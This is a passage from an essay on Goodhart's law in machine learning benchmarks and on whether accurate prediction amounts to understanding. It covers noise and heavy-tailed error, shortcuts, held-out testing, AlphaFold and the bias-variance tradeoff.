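where G is its understanding and ξ is the noise. Let G and ξ be independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The expected understanding of a model that scores m is then

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = m/2

A model's expected understanding is half its score because G and ξ have the same distribution, so on average each contributes equally to the score. About one model in 430 scores 4 or more. A model that scores exactly 4 has an expected understanding of 2, and in 95% of cases its true understanding lies between about 0.6 and 3.4.

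The table shows what happens if developers keep only the models with the highest scores.

| Models kept | Average score | Average understanding | Correlation of score and understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.01% | 5.60 | 2.80 | 0.22 |

The correlation falls, as Goodhart's law predicts, because the remaining models have similar scores and much of their order is due to luck. But average understanding keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination benign. A score of 4 overstates a model's understanding, but choosing the highest scorer is still the best way to find a model that understands. *Constructing Goodhart* makes the same point about noise in general, and adds that it is "surprisingly non-trivial" to build a model in which optimising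 a nearly correct proxy does worse than not optimising at all.

Even the disappointment is avoidable in principle. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, recommend a Bayesian estimate, which corrects each score for the expected noise, here by halving the score. Sometimes the correction changes which candidate wins. If the noise is always either +10 or −10, a candidate that scores 11 almost certainly has a true value of 1, while one that scores −7 almost certainly has a true value of 3. But the correction works only if we know how the noise behaves, and for understanding we don't, because nobody has an independent measure of it to compare with the scores.

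Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided" when a proxy is inexact. Critics can therefore assume this mechanism more safely than any other, but it does not support their stronger conclusion.

### How the link itself can break

In the extremal mechanism, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. The reported error on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Each photograph has one official label, although several labels are plausible for about a fifth of the photographs. While errors were common, a model could improve a lot by recognising objects better. As errors became rarer, more of the remaining gains may have come from guessing which of several correct labels the annotators had picked.

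*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared progress on ImageNet's original labels with progress on newly collected ones. The association between the two had weakened over time but remained significant. This is a mild failure, and the new labels still measure accuracy rather than understanding, but it shows that a proxy can become less reliable at high scores even when nobody cheats.

The causal mechanism applies when someone raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal. *SHORTKIT-ML* includes the well-documented example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain into the chest, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. A network can therefore predict pneumothorax by detecting drains. It will do well on hospital records and badly on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes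 a stranger case, in which Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans.

These cases help explain why the law might apply to networks as well as banks, even though a network's weights don't respond to incentives. Accuracy is a good sign of understanding in radiologists because they usually become accurate by studying lungs. A network in training only has to reduce its loss, and learning to detect a plastic tube may do that sooner than learning about lungs. Once the network can get most answers right by detecting the tube, there is less error left for it to learn from. A shortcut can therefore leave a network with less understanding than it would otherwise have gained.

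Finally, the adversarial mechanism involves people with goals of their own. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) cite Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. The companies' goal of a high rank differed from the users' goal of finding out which model was best.

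Test questions can also leak. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems that developers widely used to measure progress in coding. In February 2026 its publisher, OpenAI, recommended a different test because this one was "increasingly contaminated" (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The problems and their solutions were public, and Landgrebe and Smith report that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions. An accidental leak has the same effect on the score as a deliberate one, but it is closer to the causal mechanism because there is no adversary.

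### Rare large errors

In the regressional example, understanding kept rising with the score because both were normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied other distributions. They kept the equation M = G + ξ and the assumption that G and ξ are independent, and found that how understanding changes with the score depends mostly on the tail of ξ, meaning how often very large errors occur.

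| Goal G | Error ξ | What happens to G as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Power law with a sufficiently thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the correlation approaches 1 |
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, while the correlation slowly approaches 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |

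Under a power law, large errors are rare, but their probability falls slowly as their size increases. With the exponent of 3.5 that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their plots, doubling the size of an error makes it less than six times rarer. Under a normal distribution, an error of eight standard deviations is about fifty billion times rarer than an error of four.

Suppose a candidate's score, G + ξ, is 6. If G and ξ are standard normal, a split of 3 and 3 is about 8,000 times more likely than 6 and 0, so high scorers tend to have some of each. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, contrast this with a distribution whose density is proportional to exp(−√|x|). Under that distribution, 6 and 0 is nearly three times as likely as 3 and 3, so a very high score usually comes almost entirely from one source. If large errors are more common than large amounts of the goal, that source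 is usually error.

A proxy can fail in this way even when it correlates almost perfectly with the goal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot of the last case in the table, the correlation between measure and goal across all candidates is above 0.9999, yet selecting only the very highest scorers on the measure returns the goal to its starting level. As a rough rule for such cases, they suggest that keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.99.

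However, Thomas and Kwa show that if the error is independent of the goal, the worst result in the limit is no gain, which means falling back to the average but not below it. They call even this catastrophic, though one commenter on their post objected that ending up where you began is not very bad. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the analysis to language models trained on human ratings. Developers often add a penalty that keeps such a model close to its earlier version, but the penalty does not prevent the failure when the errors in the ratings have a heavy tail.

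High-scoring candidates can have less of the goal than average only if the proxy's error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the largest errors occur mostly among candidates with the lowest goal values. With one choice of parameters, the goal averages 1 across all candidates and has a correlation of 0.65 with the proxy. But one candidate in 27,000 scores above 30 on the proxy, and among those candidates the goal averages less than 0.0001.

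This dependence is plausible for prediction. A leaked answer key can add little to the score of a model that already answers most questions by understanding them, but it can provide almost the whole score of a model that understands nothing. The models with the least understanding would then have the largest errors, and a critic could argue that we should expect to find those models at the very top of a ranking.

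The theorems do not establish that this happens, since they describe scores that grow without limit and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Nobody knows the tail of the error for real models, also because finding it would again require a separate measure of understanding. The tail results are most useful for showing that a high correlation in ordinary conditions does not guarantee that a proxy will work under strong selection.

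### Whether overfitting is an instance of the law

A machine learning model overfits when it fits its training data too closely and does worse on new data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that overfitting "can be regarded as an instance of Goodhart's law". Accuracy on the training data is the proxy and accuracy on new data is the goal. Both improve at first, but as training continues, accuracy on the training data may keep improving while accuracy on new data levels off or sometimes gets worse.

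One objection is that overfitting resembles Goodhart's law only in part. Unlike Goodhart's banks, training data do not react to the model that fits them. The law also covers deliberate manipulation of a measure, which ordinary overfitting does not involve. This objection shows that the law is broader than overfitting, but overfitting could still be one instance of it.

Large networks pose a harder problem for this view because many of them fit their training data perfectly and still do very well on new data. In a pattern called double descent, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the fit to the training data improves. Harder optimisation therefore does not always do more damage, and stopping at the rise would miss the later improvement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang admit that their analysis does not explain overfitting. In one of their numerical examples, the measure of the true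 goal also rises, falls and rises again, but they have not proved that this is more than an artefact of the calculation.

It seems reasonable to count overfitting as an instance of the law if we treat the damage as possible rather than certain. But this does little to settle whether accurate models understand, because in overfitting both the proxy and the goal are kinds of accuracy. A network that detects chest drains need not overfit, since its rule may work just as well on new X-rays from the same hospital.

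### What held-out testing prevents

Held-out data are the usual protection against overfitting. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a held-out score is a good estimate of a model's average error on new cases when the test data are independent of the model, randomly sampled from the same source as the new cases, and numerous enough. ImageNet has roughly 100 test images in each of 1,000 classes, so chance changes a score by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

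Researchers often violate the first condition by reusing test data for years. *train test split* (2025) uses Ben Recht's name for the resulting problem, adaptive overfitting. To look for it, Recht and colleagues built a new version of ImageNet using the original method. Models did about 11–14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same, and the drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models. If reusing the old test had caused the drop, it should not have shrunk over time, so Recht and colleagues blamed small differences in how the two sets of images were collected.

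*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers over one hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants could check their models repeatedly against a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final result. Comparing the two rankings revealed little evidence of substantial overfitting. On this evidence, the critics' simplest claim, that competition quickly makes test scores meaningless, is wrong.

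Held-out testing can miss shortcuts. The test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works in one works in the other. For example, if half of a hospital's pneumothorax patients have chest drains, about half of those in its held-out records will too, and a model that detects the condition by looking for drains will do about as well on them. Recht calls failure on data from a different source "contextual overfitting".

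The score itself may also reward unrealistic forecasts. Suppose that a storm will bring 20 mm of rain to either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecast of 20 mm for A and none for B has an average squared error of 200. A forecast of 10 mm for each has an average squared error of only 100, even though the storm cannot bring rain to both towns. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that GraphCast, a network that beat a leading physics-based system on several measures, often produces overly smooth forecasts of this kind at longer ranges.

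A forecaster who understood the storm perfectly would also do best by answering 10 mm if they had to give one number per town. The smoothing is therefore weak evidence about what GraphCast understands. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite stronger evidence from a study by Selz and Craig, in which high-scoring weather networks failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, the way tiny changes in today's weather grow into large differences later. Woodward requires an explanation to show what would have happened if conditions had been different, and the networks failed to show this.

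### A tendency does not settle particular cases

The main reply to the argument is that Goodhart's law describes only a tendency for the correlation to break down (premise 4), so it cannot show that any particular proxy has failed. To conclude that a certain model's accuracy is poor evidence, a critic needs to show that one of the mechanisms is having a large effect in that case.

ImageNet is the best example for defenders of benchmarks. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that competition invites gaming. Statisticians would have locked the test data away, but researchers put it on the internet. Hardt writes of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*: "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image collections. Researchers also built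 a collection called ImageNot to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

However, the exact scores did not carry over, so a model's accuracy on one collection is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Hardt also doubts that the rankings of language models are as stable. Nobody outside the companies knows what data these models were trained on, and a weaker model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it.

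This evidence shows that years of strong optimisation left the link between one kind of accuracy and another largely intact. But the link between accuracy and understanding could still have weakened if the best models on every collection relied on similar shortcuts.

Landgrebe and Smith use the law in the opposite direction, to dismiss rising test scores as evidence against their claim that machines cannot achieve general intelligence. The facts they report about SWE-bench Verified do not all favour that use. OpenAI checked 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Such tests lower a model's score while leaked answers raise it, so without knowing the size of each error, we cannot tell from Goodhart's law whether the score was too high or too low.

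## The view that prediction and understanding are different goals

Some philosophers and scientists hold that predicting something and understanding it are separate achievements, so a model can predict well without understanding even if nobody ever selected it for its accuracy. Critics who apply Goodhart's law to prediction usually assume instead that accuracy was a fair measure of understanding until people began to optimise it.

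People who hold this view can accept that prediction and understanding often go together. Children's height correlates with their vocabulary because both increase with age, but measuring height is not a good way to test vocabulary. The difference from the Goodhart argument matters most when choosing a remedy. If optimisation has spoiled a good measure, a fresh test set or weaker competition should restore some of its value, but if accuracy never measured understanding, those steps will only give a better estimate of accuracy.

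### The flagpole, the barometer and the oracle

The best-known objection to Hempel and Oppenheim's thesis that explanation and prediction share one logical form is the flagpole example, which goes back to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. When the Sun is 30° above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 10/tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres, on level ground. Anyone who knows the pole's height and the Sun's angle can deduce the length of the shadow, and the deduction also explains that length. But someone who measures the shadow can use the same equation to deduce that the pole is 10 metres tall. This inference is just as reliable, yet the shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height.

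Cutting a metre off the pole shortens the shadow by about 1.7 metres, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole's height. The example shows that a cause explains its effect and not the reverse, even though we can accurately infer either from the other.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen replied with a story in which a man builds a tower just tall enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace. The builder's wish for a shadow of that length explains the tower's height. Because the wish came before the tower, the explanation still runs from cause to effect, even though the shadow seems to help explain the height.

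A sharp fall in a barometer's reading predicts a storm, but neither causes the other, since falling air pressure causes both. A model fitted to years of readings and storms could forecast storms very well, but its score would not show whether it represents the barometer as a sign of storms or as their cause. The difference would appear only if someone intervened, for example by forcing the needle down, since no storm would follow. A wider test could expose the network that detects chest drains, because it makes mistakes on untreated patients, but a model that relies on the barometer may make no such mistakes as long as nobody tampers with the instrument.

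In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch imagines that a visitor from another planet gives us an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but provides no explanations. Given a spaceship's design, the oracle could tell us that the ship would explode on take-off, but not why or how to change the design. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, because it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out, and that we still need science.

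The oracle is a harder case than the barometer because it can predict the results of interventions, such as cutting the pole or forcing the needle down, so its answers would pass Woodward's test. But it gives its users no explanation that they could grasp. Deutsch's example therefore shows that perfect predictions need not give their users understanding. It leaves open whether the oracle itself understands, since nobody knows how it works, and it might have to calculate its answers from the true laws of physics.

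### Chomsky's complaint and Norvig's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011, when the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about the success of probabilistic models trained on text. Chomsky said that this work had some successes and many failures, and that it relied on an idea of success that was new in science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He wanted principles that explain why languages have the structure they do. In his view, a model does not provide such principles, however closely it reproduces what people say.

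The computer scientist Peter Norvig answered Chomsky in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Norvig agrees that engineering success isn't the goal of science, but counts it as evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He also denies that accurate description is a new aim. He looked through one issue of *Science*, one issue of *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that all of the work was more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight, though he admits he may be biased.

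Norvig's reply is stronger on particular claims about language. Chomsky argued in 1957 that statistics could not distinguish the grammatical sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse, because neither had ever occurred. Norvig trained a crude model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it rated the grammatical sentence as about 10,000 times more probable than the reversed one. He also points out that simple principles can be wrong. In a trillion words of English text, the spelling rule "I before E" holds about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" reduces this to 75%, because words such as "science" and "ancient" are common.

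But Norvig grants that a table of all four-letter sequences would predict spelling far better than the rule without offering any concise insight into how spelling works. He therefore accepts that insight and accuracy differ, and disagrees with Chomsky mainly about how much accuracy a scientist should give up for insight.

One of Norvig's examples shows how the insight might be useful. Before the US Supreme Court convenes, every justice present shakes hands with every other. With n justices, the number of handshakes is n(n − 1)/2. A table with ten entries, for zero to nine justices, gives the same answers. Norvig calls the formula and the table the same theory, since they agree on every case that can arise. If Congress added a tenth justice, however, the formula would give 45 and the table would have no entry. Norvig gives this as a reason to find the formula more useful. It is also a reason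 to doubt that the two are the same theory, because the formula contains the fact that everyone shakes hands with everyone else and the table lists only the results.

Norvig is less fair when he compares Chomsky to Bill O'Reilly, a television host who said that nobody could explain the tides. Norvig replies that Laplace's equations describe how the tides work, and that any deeper "why" belongs to philosophy or religion. But an explanation can go beyond description without giving an ultimate reason. A harbour master can predict tides quite well from old records, but someone who knows the theory can also work out that if the Moon were twice as far away, its tide-raising force would be an eighth as strong. When Chomsky asks for principles, he is asking for this kind of knowledge about language, whether or not his own theories supplied it.

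### Breiman's case for prediction

Norvig borrows his title from *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to a data modelling culture, whose members assume that nature works by a fairly simple process, such as a straight-line relationship plus noise, and use data to estimate its parameters. The other 2% belonged to an algorithmic culture. They use whatever procedure predicts new cases well, without expecting it to resemble how nature works.

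According to Norvig, Breiman's main objection to the majority of statisticians was that their conclusions are about the model rather than about nature. A statistician who assumes a straight line will get a slope to interpret even if the real relationship is curved. Norvig adds that a leader of the Viking missions to Mars said his job was to land on the model of Mars that the geologists had given him. If a model predicts badly, there is little reason to trust what it seems to explain.

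Breiman also observed that, for complex problems, many different models usually fit the data about equally well. He took this as a reason to give up on identifying nature's true function and settle for one that predicts new data. It is an equally good reason to think that prediction and understanding are different goals, because when several incompatible models have nearly the same accuracy, we cannot use accuracy to determine which of them describes the process. The statistician Galit Shmueli later showed that a false model can even predict better than the true one.

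### The instrumentalist answer

Instrumentalists regard theories as tools for prediction, much as Osiander did in his preface to Copernicus's book. They can ask what someone with a reliable oracle would be missing. The oracle could tell a patient which treatment will work and a traveller whether a bridge will stand, which is what they want to know. If predictions served every purpose, people who also want understanding might only be wishing for a pleasant feeling.

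Some scientists take a similar position. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone quotes the theoretical physicist David Sutherland, who considers it more important that other people can reproduce a model's results than that they can interpret the model. Particle physicists already rely on networks that they cannot fully interpret. According to Malone, without machine learning they would have needed between 15% and 125% more data to measure the decays of the Higgs boson as precisely. But physicists had trained those algorithms to recognise signals that an existing theory predicted, so they already understood enough to know what to look for.

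This supports Deutsch's point that an oracle's users must first know what to ask. Suppose a spaceship's design involves 100 yes-or-no choices. There are about 10³⁰ possible designs, and an oracle that assessed a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Understanding why one design fails can rule out a huge number of others at once.

An instrumentalist can reply that a machine could also guide the search. Malone describes an automated laboratory, A-Lab, that ran 355 experiments in 17 days and reportedly made 41 new materials, although other chemists have disputed how many were new. If machines could choose good questions in every field, people would no longer need understanding to get results. Those who value understanding for its own sake would still find something missing, but instrumentalists are free not to share that value. The instrumentalist's reply seems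 convincing where the questions are already chosen, as in forecasting rain for a given town, but it is weaker in research, where much of the work is finding out which questions to ask.

### Models that people cannot follow

The oracle's users have perfect predictions that they cannot understand. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that real scientists increasingly face a milder version of this situation. She judges models by de Regt's criterion of intelligibility, under which a model is intelligible if scientists can foresee roughly what follows from it without calculating it.

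One of her examples is software that translates activity in the brain's movement area into the motion of a cursor or robotic arm. An early method assumed that each neuron fires most strongly for one preferred direction. It added up these directions, giving more weight to neurons that fired faster. If the "down" neurons fire strongly and the "left" neurons moderately, a person can see that the arm should move down and a little to the left. The method also assumed that the preferred directions were evenly spread, which is false. Newer neural networks move the cursor to its target faster, but their builders cannot roughly predict what the networks will do in this way.

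Chirimuuta attributes the older model's intelligibility to four features: it could be drawn as a diagram, its assumptions about the brain were explicit, its output was roughly proportional to its input, and its equation was written out. The networks lack all four because they gain accuracy by approximating a complicated function that is never written out. She thinks better tools for inspecting networks will make them more intelligible, but still less so than the older model. Even written out in full, a trained network's equation would have too many interacting terms for anyone to see at a glance what changing one of them would do.

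She expects this trade-off where the system is complex and scientists want to predict its behaviour outside the laboratory, but she does not claim that it exists everywhere in science. Newton's theory of gravity was both accurate and intelligible, and her argument does not rule out others like it.

Chirimuuta also supposes that the more accurate models are probably closer to what the neurons compute. If so, a network may contain nearly the right function while its users understand less than they did with the old, false model. She concludes that understanding requires an account simple enough for people to use, but not a true one. Philosophers who think understanding must rest on true beliefs will object that a scientist with a false model only feels that he understands. The older method survived for nearly three decades because it worked well enough under certain conditions. This suggests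 a compromise in which its users understood something true about the brain's contribution to simple movements and were wrong about the rest.

Some neuroscientists propose avoiding the problem by redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control. Chirimuuta rejects this because someone can use a network to predict a neuron's response without learning why the neuron computes that function rather than another. The redefinition would also make it true by definition that a good predictor provides understanding, so no experiment could count against the claim.

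### Evidence that connects a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) agrees that accurate networks often fail to explain things, but thinks people overstate the role of opacity. She thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

She begins with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling built in 1971 to study segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though every coin would have stayed put with a majority of the other kind around it. This shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, and we can learn that without knowing when each coin moved or whether a computer moved it.

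We cannot tell from Schelling's board alone whether mild preferences produced segregation in any actual city. We also need evidence about why people move, which researchers did not collect until many years later. If they had found that institutional racism accounted for all segregation, Schelling's model would have explained none of it, even though the model is completely transparent.

Sullivan applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a network that predicts disease from medical records. Its developers trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214, for 78 medical problems including schizophrenia. It was 15% more accurate than competing models, but one of its developers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict many diseases with a single model, but not why a particular patient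 develops schizophrenia. Even if we read its weights, we would not know whether the patterns it uses are among the causes of the disease or only accompany it, as a barometer's reading accompanies a storm.

Sullivan seems right that transparency is not enough, but it is less clear that opacity hardly matters. The hidden details in Schelling's model are harmless because everybody knows the rule that explains the result. With Deep Patient, the rule itself is hidden, and researchers can't easily gather evidence for a link when they don't know what it is supposed to connect. Sullivan concedes that a model would offer little understanding if we knew only its inputs and outputs. She replies that networks are less opaque than that, because developers know how they trained them and can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result. But when a map highlights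 a patch of a chest X-ray, a doctor still has to work out what the network found there.

Sullivan has since extended the comparison with Schelling in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, which argues that machine learning models in science work as highly idealised toy models, which can be useful despite bearing little resemblance to what they model. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, instead discusses them as phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves without deriving that behaviour from an underlying theory. This seems to describe Deep Patient better, because its developers started from records and a score rather than from a guess about causes that others could later test, as Schelling did.

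### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained

AlphaFold is a good test of these arguments because hardly anyone disputes its accuracy. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a characteristic shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Walker (2025), in *The Death Of The Scientist*, notes that DeepMind trained it on more than 150,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment. She also notes that it leaves out the underlying physics, the path by which a chain folds, and the range of shapes a protein moves between.

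AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without knowing the path by which it folds, partly because it uses evidence from evolution. It compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close together. The protein's shape affected which mutations survived, so inferring the shape from the mutations is reasoning from effect to cause, like calculating a flagpole's height from its shadow. Such an inference can be extremely accurate without explaining why the protein has that shape.

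AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a typical protein's shape from its sequence. But *A new kind of science* reports that many scientists deny that it solved the protein folding problem, which they take to include how and why the chain reaches that shape.

AlphaFold might still have learned some of the physics, and experiments have given mixed results. Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane (2022) compared experimental data on how proteins fold with the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold 2 and several other programs produce while predicting a structure. The shapes contained some information about the real folding paths, but less than a trivial classifier could get from features such as chain length. This is fairly weak evidence against AlphaFold having learned the physics, since nobody trained it to make its intermediate steps resemble folding.

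James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) found evidence that AlphaFold had learned some physics. A protein normally settles into a shape with low energy. When they gave AlphaFold candidate shapes without any sequences from related proteins, it ranked the good candidates above the bad ones very accurately. They concluded that it had learned an approximate energy function, and that it needs the related sequences mainly to find the right region of possible shapes to search.

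Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) then tried something closer to an intervention, using AlphaFold 3 and similar models that also predict where a small molecule attaches to a protein. They replaced the amino acids that hold the molecule in place, which should stop it from attaching there. The models often predicted the same position anyway, which a system that had fully learned the forces involved would not have done. AlphaFold has therefore probably learned some real physics, and it can recognise a plausible shape, but it can also repeat a familiar answer when the reason for that answer is gone.

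Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, call AlphaFold an oracle because it did not by itself give scientists any principle that they could apply elsewhere without computation. They would say the same of a program that discovered the best battery material in the world, if chemists could not use what makes the material work to design anything else. A biologist can use a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold to work out how a drug might attach to the protein. This increases human understanding of the drug's action, but the biologist supplies the explanation.

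### Learning from a machine's solutions

People can sometimes get a principle out of a machine's answer. Krenn and colleagues describe a computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure. The researchers expected a dense arrangement of ordinary ammonia molecules, NH₃, but the search found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from the chemistry of acids and bases, and other scientists can now apply the idea at high pressure without running a simulation. They succeeded because the answer was a structure they could look at and relate to chemistry they knew.

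Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution* that describes the concerns of Mario Krenn, who researches AI as a tool for physicists at the University of Tübingen. Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, since for him the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. An instrumentalist would regret it much less. Krenn hopes that other tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage.

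Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried to teach people concepts learned by AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess better than any human. She borrowed the idea of a zone of proximal development from education research. This zone is the range of tasks that learners can manage with help but not yet alone. Her team looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were new to strong players but still within their reach. They taught these to four grandmasters without verbal explanation, using puzzles built on positions in which AlphaZero's choice of move depended on the concept.

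The grandmasters got better at the puzzles. Their comments also suggested that they had some explicit grasp of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, although Newsroom America notes that it is hard to judge how complete that grasp was. With only four players, some of the improvement might have come from practice. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people cannot learn what a network has learned.

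Chess is an unusually favourable case. Grandmasters already know the game extremely well, and AlphaZero can supply as many positions as a teacher wants, with a strong move for each. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A grandmaster can win by reliably finding the right move, but physicists would probably not be satisfied if they could reliably pick the right equation but not justify it to their colleagues.

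## Whether a false model can predict better than a true one

Physicists who can reliably pick the right equation may still not understand it, and if they pick the equation that predicts best, they may not even have the right one. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that a model which leaves out a real cause can predict new data better than a model which includes it. Her result is about whether the effects in a model are real, but it bears on understanding because people who read a false model as a list of causes will misunderstand their subject.

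### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose that an outcome Y depends on some inputs x through a true function f, plus random noise ε with mean zero and variance σ²:

Y = f(x) + ε

A researcher fits a model f̂ to a sample and uses it to predict a new Y. A different sample would have produced a slightly different f̂, so let E[f̂] be the average prediction at x over all the samples the researcher might have drawn. We can then split the prediction error into three parts:

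Y − f̂ = ε + (f − E[f̂]) + (E[f̂] − f̂)

Squaring this gives three squared terms and three cross terms, and the cross terms average to zero. The noise in a new observation has nothing to do with the old sample. The last part averages to zero by definition, and the middle part is a fixed number. (Colbaugh, Glass and Johnson (2013), in *Predictive Non-Equilibrium Social Science*, write out the steps.) The result is

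expected squared error = σ² + (f − E[f̂])² + E[(f̂ − E[f̂])²]

or noise plus squared bias plus variance. The noise would remain even if the researcher knew f perfectly. Bias is how far the predictions miss on average over many samples, usually because the model has the wrong form. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next.

Shmueli traces the conflict between explaining and predicting partly to this equation. Researchers who want to explain try to minimise bias, because a biased model misrepresents the theory they are testing. For prediction only the total error matters, so accepting some bias helps if it removes a larger amount of variance.

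### Leaving out a real cause

Suppose that a harvest y depends on rainfall x₁ and, weakly, on fertiliser x₂:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

The noise has variance 4, and β₂ is 0.3. The two inputs are uncorrelated and standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has no intercept. One researcher fits the true model with both inputs. Another leaves out fertiliser. We score both models on new harvests at the same values of rainfall and fertiliser and average the error over those values.

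Every coefficient that a researcher has to estimate from n observations adds σ²/n to the expected error, here 4/n. The true model has two coefficients and no bias. The false model has one, but it misses the effect of fertiliser, which adds 0.3² = 0.09. The expected errors are therefore

true model: 4 + 8/n

false model: 4 + 0.09 + 4/n

| Observations | True model | False model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.32 | 4.25 |
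| 100 | 4.08 | 4.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.01 | 4.09 |

The false model predicts better than the true one with 25 observations but worse with 100. The two predict equally well when 4/n equals 0.09, at about 44 observations, so a researcher can fix this failure by collecting more data.

Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), in *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models*, studied the general problem for linear models. In the form that Shmueli gives, their condition is that leaving out q real causes lowers the expected error if

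qσ² > β₂ᵀX₂ᵀ(I − H₁)X₂β₂

X₂ contains the observed values of the omitted inputs, and β₂ their true coefficients. Multiplying by (I − H₁) removes the part of the omitted inputs' contribution that the remaining inputs can reproduce. The right side is therefore the part of the signal that the smaller model loses, and the left side is the variance it avoids. For the harvest, the condition is 4 > 0.09n.

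Shmueli lists the situations that favour the false model: noisy data, small omitted effects, strongly correlated inputs, and a small sample or a narrow range of the omitted inputs. If we double the standard deviation of the noise, or halve the effect of fertiliser, the true model starts to predict better at about 178 observations instead of 44. If rainfall and fertiliser have a correlation of 0.9, this happens at about 234, because rainfall then carries most of the information about fertiliser. The false model then also exaggerates the effect of rain by 0.27, because its estimate for rain includes much of the effect of fertiliser.

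Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991), in *Comparing the Predictive Powers of Alternative Multiple Regression Models*, had already found a condition that covers models with quite different inputs, not only a model and a shortened version of it. A true model with t parameters predicts better than a false one with m parameters if

P_t² − P_m² > (1 − P_t²)(t − m)/n

where P² is the share of the outcome's variance that a model accounts for in the whole population. The left side is the squared bias of the false model and the right side is the variance it saves. Applied to the harvest, this again gives 44 observations. They noted that applied researchers often conclude that the model with higher predictive validity is truer, and warned that this "is not a valid inference". Hjort (2026), in *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, finds a similarly sharp limit on how much error in its form a narrow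 model can tolerate, for a much wider class of models than linear regression.

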